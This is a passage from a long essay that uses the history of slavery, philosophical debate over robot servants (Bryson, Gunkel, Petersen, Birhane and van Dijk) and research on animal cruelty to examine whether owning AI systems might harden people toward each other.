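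Two details of Mann's case matter for the premise that property status licenses abuse. First, Mann did not own Lydia. Ruffin held that someone who hired a slave had an owner's authority for as long as he had her, and NC ANCHOR, an online history of the state, notes that this gave absolute power to a poor man whom slaveholders would not have thought worthy of it. Lydia's status exposed her to abuse by people who did not own her, so the premise can still hold for AI users who do not own the software they shout at. Second, a local jury had convicted Mann. Ruffin claimed to be following the settled custom of the country, but at least twelve men from the area thought Mann had gone too far, and Ruffin overturned their verdict on the basis of property law.

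### Whether property or domination did the harm

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) and concluded that property does not define slavery. People make property claims over others who are not slaves, as when one sports team sells a player to another. He defined slavery instead as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By natal alienation he meant the loss of every claim that comes with birth. A slave had parents and children, but nobody had to respect those ties. The Virginia act of 1662 fits this description, since the child of an enslaved mother inherited only her bondage under it.

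If Patterson is right, abolishing ownership may leave the worst of slavery in place. After 1865, nobody in the United States could legally own another person. But Southern states leased out convicts, arrested Black people for vagrancy and punished employers who enticed workers away from a plantation. Many Black southerners were legally free persons but still worked under threat of violence. By the same reasoning, a society could declare that AI systems are no longer property and change very little about how people treat them.

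Historians who study slave markets and credit think property mattered more than this. Walter Johnson's *Soul by Soul* (1999), a history of the New Orleans slave market, takes up the "chattel principle" of James Pennington, who escaped from slavery in Maryland. Pennington thought the bill of sale was the essence of slavery. He dismissed talk of kind masters, writing that "the system is master of them," because a kind master could go bankrupt or die, and his slaves would then be sold like anyone else's.

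Bonnie Martin showed in a 2010 article, *Slavery's Invisible Engine*, that southerners routinely mortgaged enslaved people to raise money. If the borrower failed to pay, a lender who had never met the people named in the mortgage could force their sale. Thomas Jefferson died in debt in 1826, and within months his executors put 130 people from Monticello up for auction. The sale broke up families, though neither the executors nor the creditors needed to be cruel people for this to happen.

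Patterson's account explains the degradation of living under someone else's power better than it explains why an enslaved family in Virginia could lose a child because of the price of tobacco. Ownership made enslaved people easy to sell, pledge as collateral and inherit, so people who had never given them an order could harm them.

### The claim that slavery corrupted masters

Montesquieu, a French judge and political philosopher, put the claim in general terms in book 15 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that slavery is bad for the slave because a slave can do nothing from virtue. It is also bad for the master because unlimited authority gets him used to neglecting every moral virtue, until he becomes proud, hasty, harsh and cruel. Montesquieu thought this especially dangerous in a republic, where citizens are supposed to be equal and owning slaves gives some of them power they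 should not have. He had not lived in a slave colony and offered little evidence. He also thought slavery had some basis in reason in countries so hot that only fear would make people work.

Jefferson had far more experience of slaveholding, having enslaved more than 600 people over his life. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the early 1780s, he describes a child who watches a parent rage at a slave, copies the parent's expression, and puts on "the same airs in the circle of smaller slaves". He says that only a prodigy could grow up this way with his morals intact, and that the child's presence should be reason enough for a parent to keep his temper but usually isn't.

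David Levy's fear about parents who scream at robots is almost identical to Jefferson's fear about slaveholders who rage in front of their children. But the son in Jefferson's account learns to treat enslaved children as his father treats enslaved adults, so the cruelty spreads to other enslaved people rather than to free people. Jefferson also claims that slavery damages the manners of the whole people and makes them idle, but he gives no comparable scene of a planter's son tyrannising free neighbours.

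George Mason, another Virginian slaveholder, told the Constitutional Convention in August 1787 that "every master of slaves is born a petty tyrant". He also complained that slavery made poor people despise work. Mason was arguing for a power to stop further imports of slaves. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina replied that Virginia would gain from this, because it already had more slaves than it needed and its slaves would rise in value if imports ended. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said he could not judge the effects of slavery on character because he had never owned a slave. He added that if the question was a moral one, the convention ought to free the slaves already in the country.

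Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, described how having power over a slave changed one woman. When he was a child, his owner's family sent him to live in Baltimore with Sophia Auld, who had never had a slave under her control before. In his *Narrative* (1845) he recalls that she fed the hungry, comforted mourners and began to teach him the alphabet. Her husband ordered her to stop, saying that teaching a slave to read was unlawful and unsafe. She obeyed, and in time became angrier than her husband if she saw Douglass with a newspaper. Douglass attributed the change to "the fatal poison of irresponsible power".

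His account has an advantage over the others because it compares the same person before and after. He also says she lost her kindness in general, which implies that the effect carried over to other people. But he saw much more of how she treated him than of how she treated her neighbours, and her husband's orders contributed to the change. Douglass was also writing to persuade northern readers to oppose slavery, and a story in which slavery ruins a good white woman would move readers who cared little about what it did to Black children.

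All four had political purposes, but that doesn't mean they lied, and an enslaved boy and a man who enslaved hundreds describe strikingly similar processes. Ruffin defended slavery but wrote that the discipline it required was a curse to free people as well as slaves. People tend to be more believable when they admit something that hurts their own side, although his regrets also made a brutal judgment sound reluctant.

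Other contemporaries thought slavery affected free people differently. Edmund Burke told the British Parliament in 1775 that slaveholders in the southern colonies were unusually attached to liberty because, for them, freedom was a rank as well as a right. If so, a man could tyrannize his slaves while scrupulously respecting other white men's rights. None of these writers counted cases or compared slaveholders with similar people who owned no slaves, so their testimony cannot show which pattern was more common.

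### White attitudes 150 years later

Modern researchers can compare places, though not the same people before and after. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) asked whether white southerners' views today depend on how common slavery once was where they live. They matched the enslaved share of each county's population in the 1860 census with surveys from 2006 to 2011. The surveys covered more than 40,000 white people in 1,329 counties across the former Confederate states, Missouri and Kentucky.

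The surveys recorded whether people identified as Democrats, whether they supported affirmative action, and how far they agreed with statements that express racial resentment. One statement was that Black people should work their way up as Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans had. Older surveys, from 1984 to 1998, asked people to rate their warmth towards white and Black people from 0 to 100.

Acharya and colleagues compared counties within the same state and adjusted for many county features in 1860, including population, the size and value of farms, inequality in landholding, and access to railways and rivers. The middle column below shows the adjusted estimates for a county whose enslaved share was 20 percentage points higher (about one standard deviation).

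| Measure among white residents | Difference with a 20-point higher enslaved share | Difference when estimated from cotton suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Identify as Democrats | 2.3 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Support affirmative action | 3 points lower | 5 points lower |
| Racial resentment, on a five-point scale | 0.08 higher | 0.16 higher |
| Extra warmth towards white people | 7 degrees higher | 10 degrees higher |

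The differences in the first three rows of the middle column are small, at about 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. The difference in warmth is larger, at 0.32, but it is based on only 50 counties, compared with more than 1,000 for each of the others. Identifying as a Democrat is an indirect measure of racial attitudes, since people choose parties for many reasons.

The right-hand column comes from a method meant to account for causes the researchers could not measure. Planters held more slaves where soil and climate suited cotton. Racial views did not affect soil or climate, so if counties suited to cotton are more conservative today, slavery is a likely reason. This reasoning works only if cotton suitability has not influenced white attitudes in some other way, such as by keeping a county rural. Acharya and colleagues tested this outside the South, where cotton suitability could not have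 worked through slavery, and found that its relationship with attitudes was very small or ran in the opposite direction.

Another possible explanation is that white people are more conservative where many Black people live now, since a county's enslaved share in 1860 is closely correlated (0.77) with its Black share in 2000. However, adjusting for the present Black share barely changed the estimates. Income gaps between Black and white residents did not account for the pattern either. Hostile white people might have moved to former slaveholding counties while tolerant ones left, but migrants into and out of those counties between 1935 and 1940 looked much like migrants elsewhere. This migration check is weaker than the others because it covers only five years out of 150.

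### Habit, interest or the shock of abolition

Acharya and colleagues argue that white attitudes diverged mainly after slavery ended, which differs from the explanation Montesquieu would have given. Emancipation gave Black people votes and wages, which threatened white landowners most where slavery had been most common. Those landowners encouraged violence and racist norms to keep wages low and stop Black people from voting. Poorer white people joined in, and parents passed the attitudes on to their children.

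Several of their findings fit this account. Counties where the enslaved share was 10 points higher had nearly two more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930. The influence of slavery was also weaker where tractors spread quickly in the 1930s and landowners needed fewer workers. Where tractor numbers did not grow, a 10-point higher enslaved share went with a 1.8-point lower share of Democrats among white people today, compared with 0.2 points where tractors spread fastest. The link with slavery was as strong among white people born after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, few of whom could remember legal segregation.

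Bateman and Schickler (2023), in *Deeper Roots*, dispute the timing. They found that districts with more slavery were already voting for harsher policies well before the Civil War. Their summary on the blog Broadstreet, under the same title, describes votes in Virginia's legislature on whether to restrict free Black people's right to learn to read and whether to consider abolition. The more slaves in a legislator's district, the more likely he was to take the anti-Black side. Acharya and colleagues had relied on 1851 elections in Georgia and Mississippi, where support for the more radical pro-slavery side seemed unrelated to how common slavery was. Bateman and Schickler argue that old party loyalties had hidden the relationship. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2023), in *Slavery, Politics, and Causality*, still hold that prewar attitudes cannot easily explain the pattern.

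Bateman and Schickler accept that slavery had a lasting effect on white attitudes and do not challenge the use of cotton suitability. But the date of the divergence matters to the moral-spillover argument. If white attitudes diverged only after abolition, it was because landowners had lost their human property and wanted to recover their power. Machines that do not compete with their owners for votes or wages might never provoke such a struggle over interests. If the divergence came earlier, daily mastery over enslaved people may have hardened people, as Jefferson thought. But an earlier divergence could also have arisen because people comfortable with slavery moved to where it was common, or because slaveholders had practical reasons to stop free Black people from reading or helping others to escape.

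A study of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves, supports the view that events after the war mattered. Chyn, Haggag and Stuart (2024), in *Inequality and Racial Backlash*, found that counties with a Bureau office initially gave fewer votes to the Democratic Party, which opposed Black civil rights at the time. This effect faded as federal oversight weakened, and a racial backlash emerged.

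The statistics in this kind of research are also open to doubt. Neighbouring counties resemble each other, so a thousand counties do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that this may make many studies linking the present to the distant past look far more certain than they are. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides that re-examines 25 well-known results, includes the slavery study among those whose effects shrank after adjustments for region and geographical trends. The link between slavery and present attitudes is probably real, since researchers on both sides of the dispute about timing accept it, but its exact size is highly uncertain.

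### Free Black people and poor white people

Surveys of white people's attitudes towards Black people measure effects on the descendants of the enslaved group. The moral-spillover argument, however, requires harm to people outside the category of those held as property. Free Black people were legally outside that category, and the harm to them is easy to document.

In another 1705 act, reproduced as Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act declaring who shall not bear office in this country*, the assembly barred Black, "mulatto" and Indian people from public office. The act counted the great-grandchild of a Black person as a mulatto, so even a man born free, to parents born free, could be ineligible. Under the slave code of the same year, any Black person, "bond or free", who raised a hand against a white Christian could receive thirty lashes. Virginia also took the vote from free Black people. According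 to Teaching American History's *An Act Concerning Servants and Slaves*, the Board of Trade in London asked why a free man should lose his vote because of his complexion, and the lieutenant governor answered that the colony had to keep Africans under control, whether slave or free.

Slavery also harmed free people who resembled the enslaved or shared their ancestry. Courts in the slave states generally presumed that a Black person was a slave unless there was proof of freedom, so a free man without his papers risked being sold. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the United States Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, even if free. It is hard to say how much of this harm slavery caused, because historians have long disagreed about whether racism led to slavery or grew out of it. But slavery caused some of it, since lawmakers repeatedly defended restrictions on free Black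 people as a way to protect slavery.

The effects on poor white people were mixed. In the 1660s, when many English servants and Black slaves worked together, Virginia's assembly punished servants who ran away with slaves. An act of 1661, included in CSULB's collection *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, required English servants to make up the time the slaves had missed as well as their own, because slaves who already served for life could not make up time by serving longer. Under a later act, if a slave died or disappeared during the escape, the servants owed 4,500 pounds of tobacco or four years' service between them.

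Virginia's code of 1705 forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without an order from a justice of the peace, but gave slaves no such protection. Edmund Morgan argued in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that privileges like this tied poor white Virginians to the planters and let white men regard each other as equals. Degrading slaves may therefore have led white men to treat each other better. That effect would run counter to the cruel habits argument, under which a man who grows used to whipping slaves should become rougher with everyone.

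Homicide among white southerners partly tests that prediction. They have long killed each other more often than white northerners have, and some historians blame slavery. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that the cause was a tradition of avenging insults, which herders had brought from Britain and Ireland. They pointed out that white homicide was more common in the hills and dry plains, where there had been few slaves, than in the old plantation counties. Other researchers have questioned that comparison. If it is right, white people were not most violent towards each other in the places where slavery had been most common.

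Slavery probably harmed poor white people more through low public spending and a weaker economy than through how others treated them personally. Frieden and colleagues (2026), in an article on Reconstruction, note that the slaveholders who governed the South before the war had neglected education and other public goods, and that governments invested heavily in them afterward. Bleakley and Rhode compared land along the border between free and slave states and found fewer people and lower farm values on the slave side. *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border*, a working paper that disputes their analysis, finds that the negative effects become statistically significant only from 1840.

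### Why slavery is a poor test for machines

Slavery in the American South shows that a legal category can enable cruelty and that the effects can outlast the category. Ruffin overturned a jury's conviction of a man for assaulting a slave because he thought property in slaves required it. If Acharya and colleagues are right, white Southerners' attitudes five generations after abolition still varied with how common slavery had been where they lived. Both the ruling and this pattern would be hard to explain if legal categories were mere labels.

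But slavery was legal in every southern county in 1860, and the counties differed only in how many people their residents enslaved. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if southerners had dominated the same people without owning them, or if a law had given those people some rights. It provides little evidence about the effect of classifying people as property, which the argument about AI depends on.

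A greater difficulty for the comparison with AI is that enslaved people were human. Slaveholders had to deny the obvious claims of people who could speak, reason, love their children and resist, and much of the law and violence described here served to suppress those claims. An AI system's owner has no such claims to suppress if the system has no interests, but the comparison is closer if it does.

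Harm from owning AI would also spread differently. A free Black Virginian suffered because officials associated him with the enslaved. For ownership of AI to harm people in the same way, others would have to associate those people with machines. This might happen to call-centre workers whom customers take for chatbots, but people do not inherit that resemblance, and an employer could remove it by having workers prove that they are human. Any comparison with slavery also has to account for slaveholders' other property. Gaius listed slaves alongside oxen and mules, but Montesquieu, who argued that owning slaves made masters cruel, did not say the same about owning mules.

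## Comparing AI systems to slaves

In the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle calls a slave a living piece of property and a tool in charge of other tools. He then imagines tools that could work on command or see for themselves what needed doing. If shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves.

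Writers on technology still quote the passage because it suggests that a good enough tool could replace a slave, although Aristotle wasn't criticising slavery and went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. He also thought a slave's job was to help his master live rather than to manufacture things. By that standard, an AI system that answers its owner's letters and runs the household fills a role closer to a slave's than a power loom does.

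The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and derives from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, gives this origin as one reason for talking about robot rights rather than AI rights. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial living matter and sells them as cheap workers, until they revolt and kill almost everyone.

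People who argue about whether AI systems are like slaves often disagree because they have different machines in mind. Some picture a machine like Aristotle's self-moving tool, which would make slaves unnecessary, and others picture one like Čapek's robot, which is a new kind of slave.

### Bryson's case for owned servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks of robots as something like Aristotle's tool. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that companies should build and sell robots as slaves rather than companions, and that the law should treat them that way. She says she means "servants you own", although the word "slaves" normally refers to people. She thinks servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a machine can be a servant without being a person. She therefore thinks it would be wrong to let owners believe their robots are people.

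Part of her argument is that blaming a robot would excuse the people responsible for the damage. When a tool causes damage, the fault usually lies with its operator or, if it was badly made, its manufacturer. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the private soldiers at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees, while ignoring the commanders who created the conditions there. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. If a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport.

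In the railway example, automation was enough to let the company avoid responsibility, even though nobody at the station mistook a ticket machine for a person. Refusing to call machines persons would rule out the excuse that a machine is responsible for its own actions, which the Air Canada case suggests companies will try, but it would still leave the railway's passengers stranded.

Bryson offers less support for her claim that humanising robots dehumanises people. Most of the chapter concerns wasted time, wasted money and misplaced blame, and she cites no experiment in which people thought less of each other after dealing with a humanised machine. Her remarks on human identity do suggest how this could happen. She complains that people grant humanity to anything that senses, acts, remembers and speaks. If those abilities were enough to make a machine a person, someone who had lost her speech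 and memory to dementia might start to seem less of a person.

Bryson places the main duty on robot builders, who must make machines that nobody owes anything to. They should mass-produce robots' bodies and back up their memories elsewhere, so that no one would hesitate over whether to save a robot or a human from a burning building. They should also make robots look as little like humans as possible. Bryson wants robots to actually be interchangeable, unlike the people whom slave traders treated as interchangeable.

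She doesn't expect everyone to stop talking to their robots. She notes that some people talk to plants and doorknobs, but their relatives and neighbours know that doorknobs don't understand. That safeguard is weaker for a chatbot that can hold a conversation, because the neighbours may also be unsure whether it understands.

### What the word "slave" brings with it

Bryson later regretted her title. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had assumed everyone agreed humans can't be slaves, so calling robots slaves would make it obvious that they weren't human. She came to see that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she stopped using the line in talks. In a 2021 update, she wrote that the metaphor might now seem "insane", although engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for controlling and controlled devices.

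She kept the argument after giving up the slogan. In a 2016 update, she agreed that nobody should own a being that matters morally, but added that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they shouldn't manufacture such beings. She regards Čapek's robots as modified clones and says owning them would be unethical and would permanently damage them.

Her critics think that finding another word would not solve the problem, because people wanted slaves before they had the machines. The Conversation (2018) describes talk about AI as expressing hopes for "better and better slaves". In about 1930 the American electrical company Westinghouse exhibited a robot in the form of a Black man in overalls and called it Rastus, a stock name for Black characters in minstrel shows. In 1957 the American magazine *Mechanix Illustrated* promised readers that slavery would be back by 1965, with robots as the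 slaves who would dress them and comb their hair.

Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora develop this criticism furthest in their book *Surrogate Humanity* (2019). They argue that modern ideas of freedom developed around people who were free because someone else, usually enslaved, colonised or female, did their menial work. A machine meant to free its owner from drudgery takes over that role. The owner still thinks of freedom as being served by someone who doesn't count, and this can be true even if the machine feels nothing.

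They also argue that the fantasy of a machine servant hides the people who do the work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, takes its name from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". A customer who sends tasks and gets answers back through a web page can easily forget that a person did the work.

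Their argument is persuasive about where the image of the robot servant came from, but the image's effect today is less clear. Rastus was plainly a product of racism in 1930, but that doesn't show that it made anyone who saw it more racist. A person who asks a plain grey speaker to set a timer may not be thinking of servants. The hidden workers are better evidence of harm, because a company can pay people less and treat them worse if customers don't know they exist.

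### Gunkel on masters and on the choice between person and thing

Gunkel has argued with Bryson's chapter for years. In slides for a talk, Gunkel (2019) separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and cites Bryson as someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second. Bryson accepts that engineers might one day build a machine that meets today's requirements for moral status, but denies that this possibility makes building one desirable.

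David Gunkel objects that Joanna Bryson's position asks too much of people, because they already respond socially to machines that talk and move, and treating such machines as mere instruments requires constant self-denial. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he also argues that slavery harmed masters and their institutions as well as the enslaved. He calls Bryson's proposal "Slavery 2.0". He allows that it would differ from human bondage, but thinks that even mastery over instruments might corrupt people.

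Gunkel cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who travelled down the Ohio River in the 1830s, as evidence of what slavery did to masters. Tocqueville found industry and prosperity on the bank where slavery was banned, and idleness on the bank where it was legal, because white people there associated work with slaves and thought it beneath them. This suggests that spillover can happen without cruelty. Even if everyone speaks politely to machines, people who come to regard cleaning or answering telephones as machines' work may lose respect for those who still do it for a living.

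Hegel's account of master and slave, in *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), suggests a further harm. The master depends on the slave's work and loses touch with the world the slave shapes. An owner who leaves every task to a machine could become just as dependent. But this harm comes from delegating work, so it would remain even if the machine were legally a person and well paid.

Gunkel traces the division between persons and things to Gaius, and says that a robot falls between the two and fits neither category. He gives the example of delivery robots. Legislators in twelve American states had given them the rights of pedestrians, so that people would know who goes first at a crossing, without having to decide whether the robots were persons.

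A rule giving robots a pedestrian's right of way at crossings shows that property and full personhood are not the only options. Bryson could still accept such a rule, since it is compatible with ownership and leaves the company responsible for accidents. The history of slavery also shows the danger of a status between person and thing, because slaveholders treated enslaved people as whichever suited them at the time. A robot company might likewise claim a pedestrian's right of way for its machine and then blame the machine for a collision.

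### Birhane and van Dijk on the people behind the machines

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with Bryson that human wellbeing should come first but reject the word "slave". They think Bryson concedes too much by accepting that it is legitimate in principle to ask whether robots have a status that could give them rights. They argue that robots are artefacts people use within their social practices, so refusing a robot rights doesn't deprive it of anything.

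They also think the comparison insults people. Supporters of robot rights sometimes present robots as next in a line of excluded groups that begins with slaves and women. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), critics reply that comparing these groups to robots dehumanises actual human beings. Enslaved people already had a claim to the rights that lawmakers denied them. Describing machines as next in line suggests that enslaved people were once in the same position as machines, as things that had not yet been given rights.

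That criticism is right about many slogans, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. Frederick Douglass described how valuers ranked men and women with horses, sheep and swine when his owner's estate was divided. He compared their legal treatment in order to condemn it, and nobody takes him to mean that people resemble swine. A writer can compare how property law treats different things without implying that the things are alike. The comparison becomes insulting when the writer treats the machine's claim as equal to the slave's before anyone has shown that the machine has one.

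Birhane and van Dijk's practical argument is that the debate takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make OpenAI's ChatGPT less toxic. We know those workers can suffer without having to settle any question about consciousness. This doesn't show that people who worry about robots care less about Kenyans, a claim that would need separate evidence. But a discussion of servitude in AI is incomplete if it covers only the software.

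Bryson's view has one advantage over theirs. She thinks engineers could build a machine that can suffer, so she gives them a duty not to. If machines are simply the wrong kind of thing to have rights, engineers don't need to take this care.

### If the machine has no inner life

The comparison with slavery fails at the most important point when the machine has no experiences or interests. Nobody has taken such a machine from its family or forced it to work against its will, and in Patterson's terms, it has no claims of birth to lose.

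The usual account of how slavery corrupted masters also fits AI systems badly. A tool doesn't resist as enslaved people did, so its owner has no need to whip it or to persuade himself that its pain doesn't matter.

The owner of an AI system could still come to expect instant obedience from a waiter, as Gu and colleagues fear, but the cause would be the system's obedience rather than its status as property.

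Tocqueville observed that free people in the American slave states looked down on work because slaves did it. This parallel with AI is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what people think of the work rather than on what the machine feels. Cleaners, carers and call-centre staff would be at risk of being looked down on in the same way. Giving the machines rights would do little for these workers, and raising their pay might do more.

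### If the machine has interests

A machine that could suffer, or that had plans of its own, would resemble Čapek's robot more than Aristotle's tool, and owning it could wrong it directly. Bryson agrees, so her disagreement with supporters of robot rights is about whether such machines will exist and who should prevent them.

It may be difficult to avoid building machines that can suffer. In *R.U.R.*, one of the factory's scientists works on making robots feel pain, because robots that feel nothing keep injuring themselves. Bryson argues in effect that a machine can detect and report damage without minding it. That seems right for a simple sensor, but researchers who don't know what produces suffering in animals can't be certain that they have left it out of a complicated machine.

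"The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is about a machine whose status is uncertain. A scientist wants to dismantle Data, an android officer, to learn how to build more of him. Data resigns rather than submit, and the scientist answers that Data is Starfleet's property and can't resign. At the hearing, the officer arguing for ownership detaches Data's hand and switches him off.

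Captain Picard, who defends Data, is losing until a friend remarks that societies have always had disposable creatures to do the work nobody else wants. Picard then argues that a ruling about one android would apply to every copy, and the scientist hopes to make thousands. If the court is wrong about Data, he says, it will have created a race of slaves. The judge says she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, but rules that he isn't property and is free to choose.

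The argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to prove that Data is conscious. When androids or software can be copied, a mistake about one machine becomes a mistake about all its copies. However, copying also increases the harm from the opposite mistake, since thousands of machines that aren't conscious could gain freedoms to people's detriment. The choice is easier on television because a human actor plays Data, and the character has had a season and a half to form friendships. Bryson mentions the Data episodes among the stories that have persuaded science-fiction fans that they have obligations to anything that perceives, communicates and remembers.

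Picard's argument is also mainly about androids. He tells the judge that her ruling will reveal what kind of people they are, so he treats it as a sign of their character rather than a cause of how they treat each other. The precedent could harm humans only if a court declared Data property for a reason that also applied to some humans, such as having replaceable body parts. Laws that give rights to every human being, whatever their abilities, are meant to prevent courts from extending that reasoning to humans.

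Spillover is more likely to happen through suppression. Owners of a being that pleaded for its freedom would need reasons to ignore the plea, and learning to discount one kind of plea may make it easier to discount others. Even so, this harm would only add to the existing reasons for freeing the being.

The judge's reliance on Data's freedom to choose matches how people reason about ownership. In online experiments, participants read about someone who had bought or created a being, then judged whether that person owned it. They were less likely to say yes when the story described the being as autonomous, whether it was a human, an alien, a robot or a humanlike biological creation. So for most people, buying or making something isn't enough to establish ownership, whereas in Bryson's account it usually is.

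In four further experiments, 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised their moral concern more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy increased their sense of threat more. People might therefore hesitate to call an autonomous machine property but still want it under firm control.

Neither set of experiments tests the moral-spillover argument directly, because the researchers varied what the machine was like, not its status as property.

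### If the machine wants to serve

In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defended building a robot that has interests but wants most of all to do its owner's laundry. He argued that slavery is wrong largely because it forces people to live against their own desires, while this robot would be living by its desires. Giving it the wish to do laundry would not be brainwashing, since it had no earlier desires to override. Without that wish, this particular robot might never have existed.

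Petersen's best point is that no one chooses their first desires. People get them from evolution and their parents. A nurse who has always loved caring for others is not a slave to her upbringing. If a designer has to give a robot some desires, useful ones seem no worse than useless ones.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe, with a mind as rich as a human's, that its makers have designed to die joyfully on a mission into the Sun. They object to this design despite the probe's joy, because its makers have built something of great value that can't recognise its own value. They propose that any AI with a claim to human-level moral concern should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those that suit its creators.

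In a 1973 article, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who always gladly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she thinks that is her place. Her contentment doesn't show that nothing is wrong, since she has misunderstood what she is entitled to. The case of a robot built to serve gladly is worse in one respect, because the person who benefits from its misunderstanding also created that misunderstanding. *Sex Robot Matters* (2017) connects Aristotle's description of the slave as a living tool to Ovid's story of Pygmalion, who tired of the local prostitutes and carved a woman from ivory. Venus brings the statue to life, and the woman marries Pygmalion without anyone asking whether she wants to.

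Petersen could accept much of this. A robot might have self-respect, consider other ways to live and still prefer doing laundry. But it must then be able to leave if it changes its mind, which property can't do. His argument can therefore justify creating a person who wants to wash clothes, but not selling that person.

A willing servant would also change the spillover argument. Its owner would meet no resistance and might never be cruel, so the argument about cruel habits would mostly not apply. The danger would be that people surrounded by beings that really were happy to serve might find it easier to believe the same of a cleaner who can't afford to quit. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were content, though Douglass wrote from experience that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright even invented a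 disease, drapetomania, to explain why some slaves ran away.

Arguments for creating robot servants can also be applied to people. In 2007 Petersen looked for differences between designing robots that are eager to serve and genetically engineering humans who are. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he argued that it would be permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who want to do unpleasant work. Most readers will probably take the conclusion about organic people as a reason to reject the argument for robots. Anyone who accepts it for robots has to explain why a company shouldn't create human workers designed to want their jobs.

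## Animals as property and the treatment of people

Owning animals is a closer test than slavery of how owning AI systems might affect people, because animals are not human either. The law lets people own animals almost everywhere, and people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Nearly everyone agrees that animals can suffer. If owning and using other beings hardens people towards each other, the effect should already appear among those who hurt or kill animals. Researchers have looked for it in the criminal records of animal abusers, in towns with slaughterhouses, and in people's beliefs about how much humans differ from animals.

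### Animal abusers and their neighbours

Criminologists use the term "graduation hypothesis" for the idea that people progress from tormenting animals to murder, as in Hogarth's engravings. Arnold Arluke and three colleagues tested it in 1999 using records from Massachusetts. They matched each of 153 people whom an animal protection society had prosecuted for cruelty with a neighbour of the same sex and about the same age, then looked up everyone's criminal record.

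The animal abusers were about five times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of violence against people, but they were also about four times as likely to have one for property crime and about three times as likely to have one for drugs or disorderly conduct. Becoming hardened to an animal's suffering gives a person no obvious reason to steal, so hardening can't explain the whole pattern. Violence against people also came before the cruelty about as often as after it, which doesn't fit that explanation either. Arluke and his colleagues concluded that cruelty to animals is one of many things that antisocial people do.

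Even campaigners who want stronger cruelty laws now mostly accept that cruelty to animals does not always lead to violence against people. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) stresses that cruelty is a warning sign that others in the household may be in danger. But it adds that, according to most research, cruelty is one of several antisocial behaviours a person may engage in, and not always a first step towards such violence. Glenn Walters combined earlier studies in 2013 and found that cruelty to animals was linked about as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime.

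Studies that follow children as they grow up are better at establishing whether cruelty to animals comes before violence toward people. Kimberly Becker and colleagues followed children for ten years and reported in 2004 that those who had been cruel to animals admitted to violent crime more often as teenagers. However, cruelty was also more common among children whose parents were violent to each other or harsh with them. A boy who grows up in such a home may learn to hit both the dog and his classmates, without the first habit causing the second.

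Reports about notorious killers are much weaker evidence. Ascione's *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* cites a study of nine American school shootings in which 5 of the 11 attackers had allegedly abused animals. That figure means little without knowing how many other boys of the same age had done so, and people search a killer's past for cruelty far more closely than they search his classmates'. Ascione, who also worked on the Massachusetts study, notes that researchers have no consistent definition of animal abuse. One may count a child who pulls the legs off insects, while another counts only a child who tortures a pet.

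Because of this research, a social worker deciding whether to visit a home can treat animal cruelty as a warning sign. The research gives much weaker support to the moral-spillover argument, which requires that cruelty cause violence. It also provides very little evidence about the effects of treating animals as property. The people in the Massachusetts study had gone beyond what the law lets an owner do, and people who break one law often break others. To learn whether the cruelty that ownership permits also harms people, researchers have to study people who hurt animals legally.

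### Slaughterhouses and crime

In *The Jungle*, his novel about the Chicago stockyards, Upton Sinclair wrote that men who "crack the heads of animals all day" get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) tested this idea by examining whether crime in a county rose when its number of slaughterhouse workers rose, using data on 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. They compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as location or history. They also adjusted for changes in unemployment, poverty, migration, the number of young men and several other factors.

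To separate the effect of killing animals from that of other hard factory work, they also looked at five other industries: iron and steel forging, truck trailers, metal stamping for vehicles, sign making and industrial laundering. If low pay and dangerous, repetitive work caused the crime, jobs in these industries should have raised it too.

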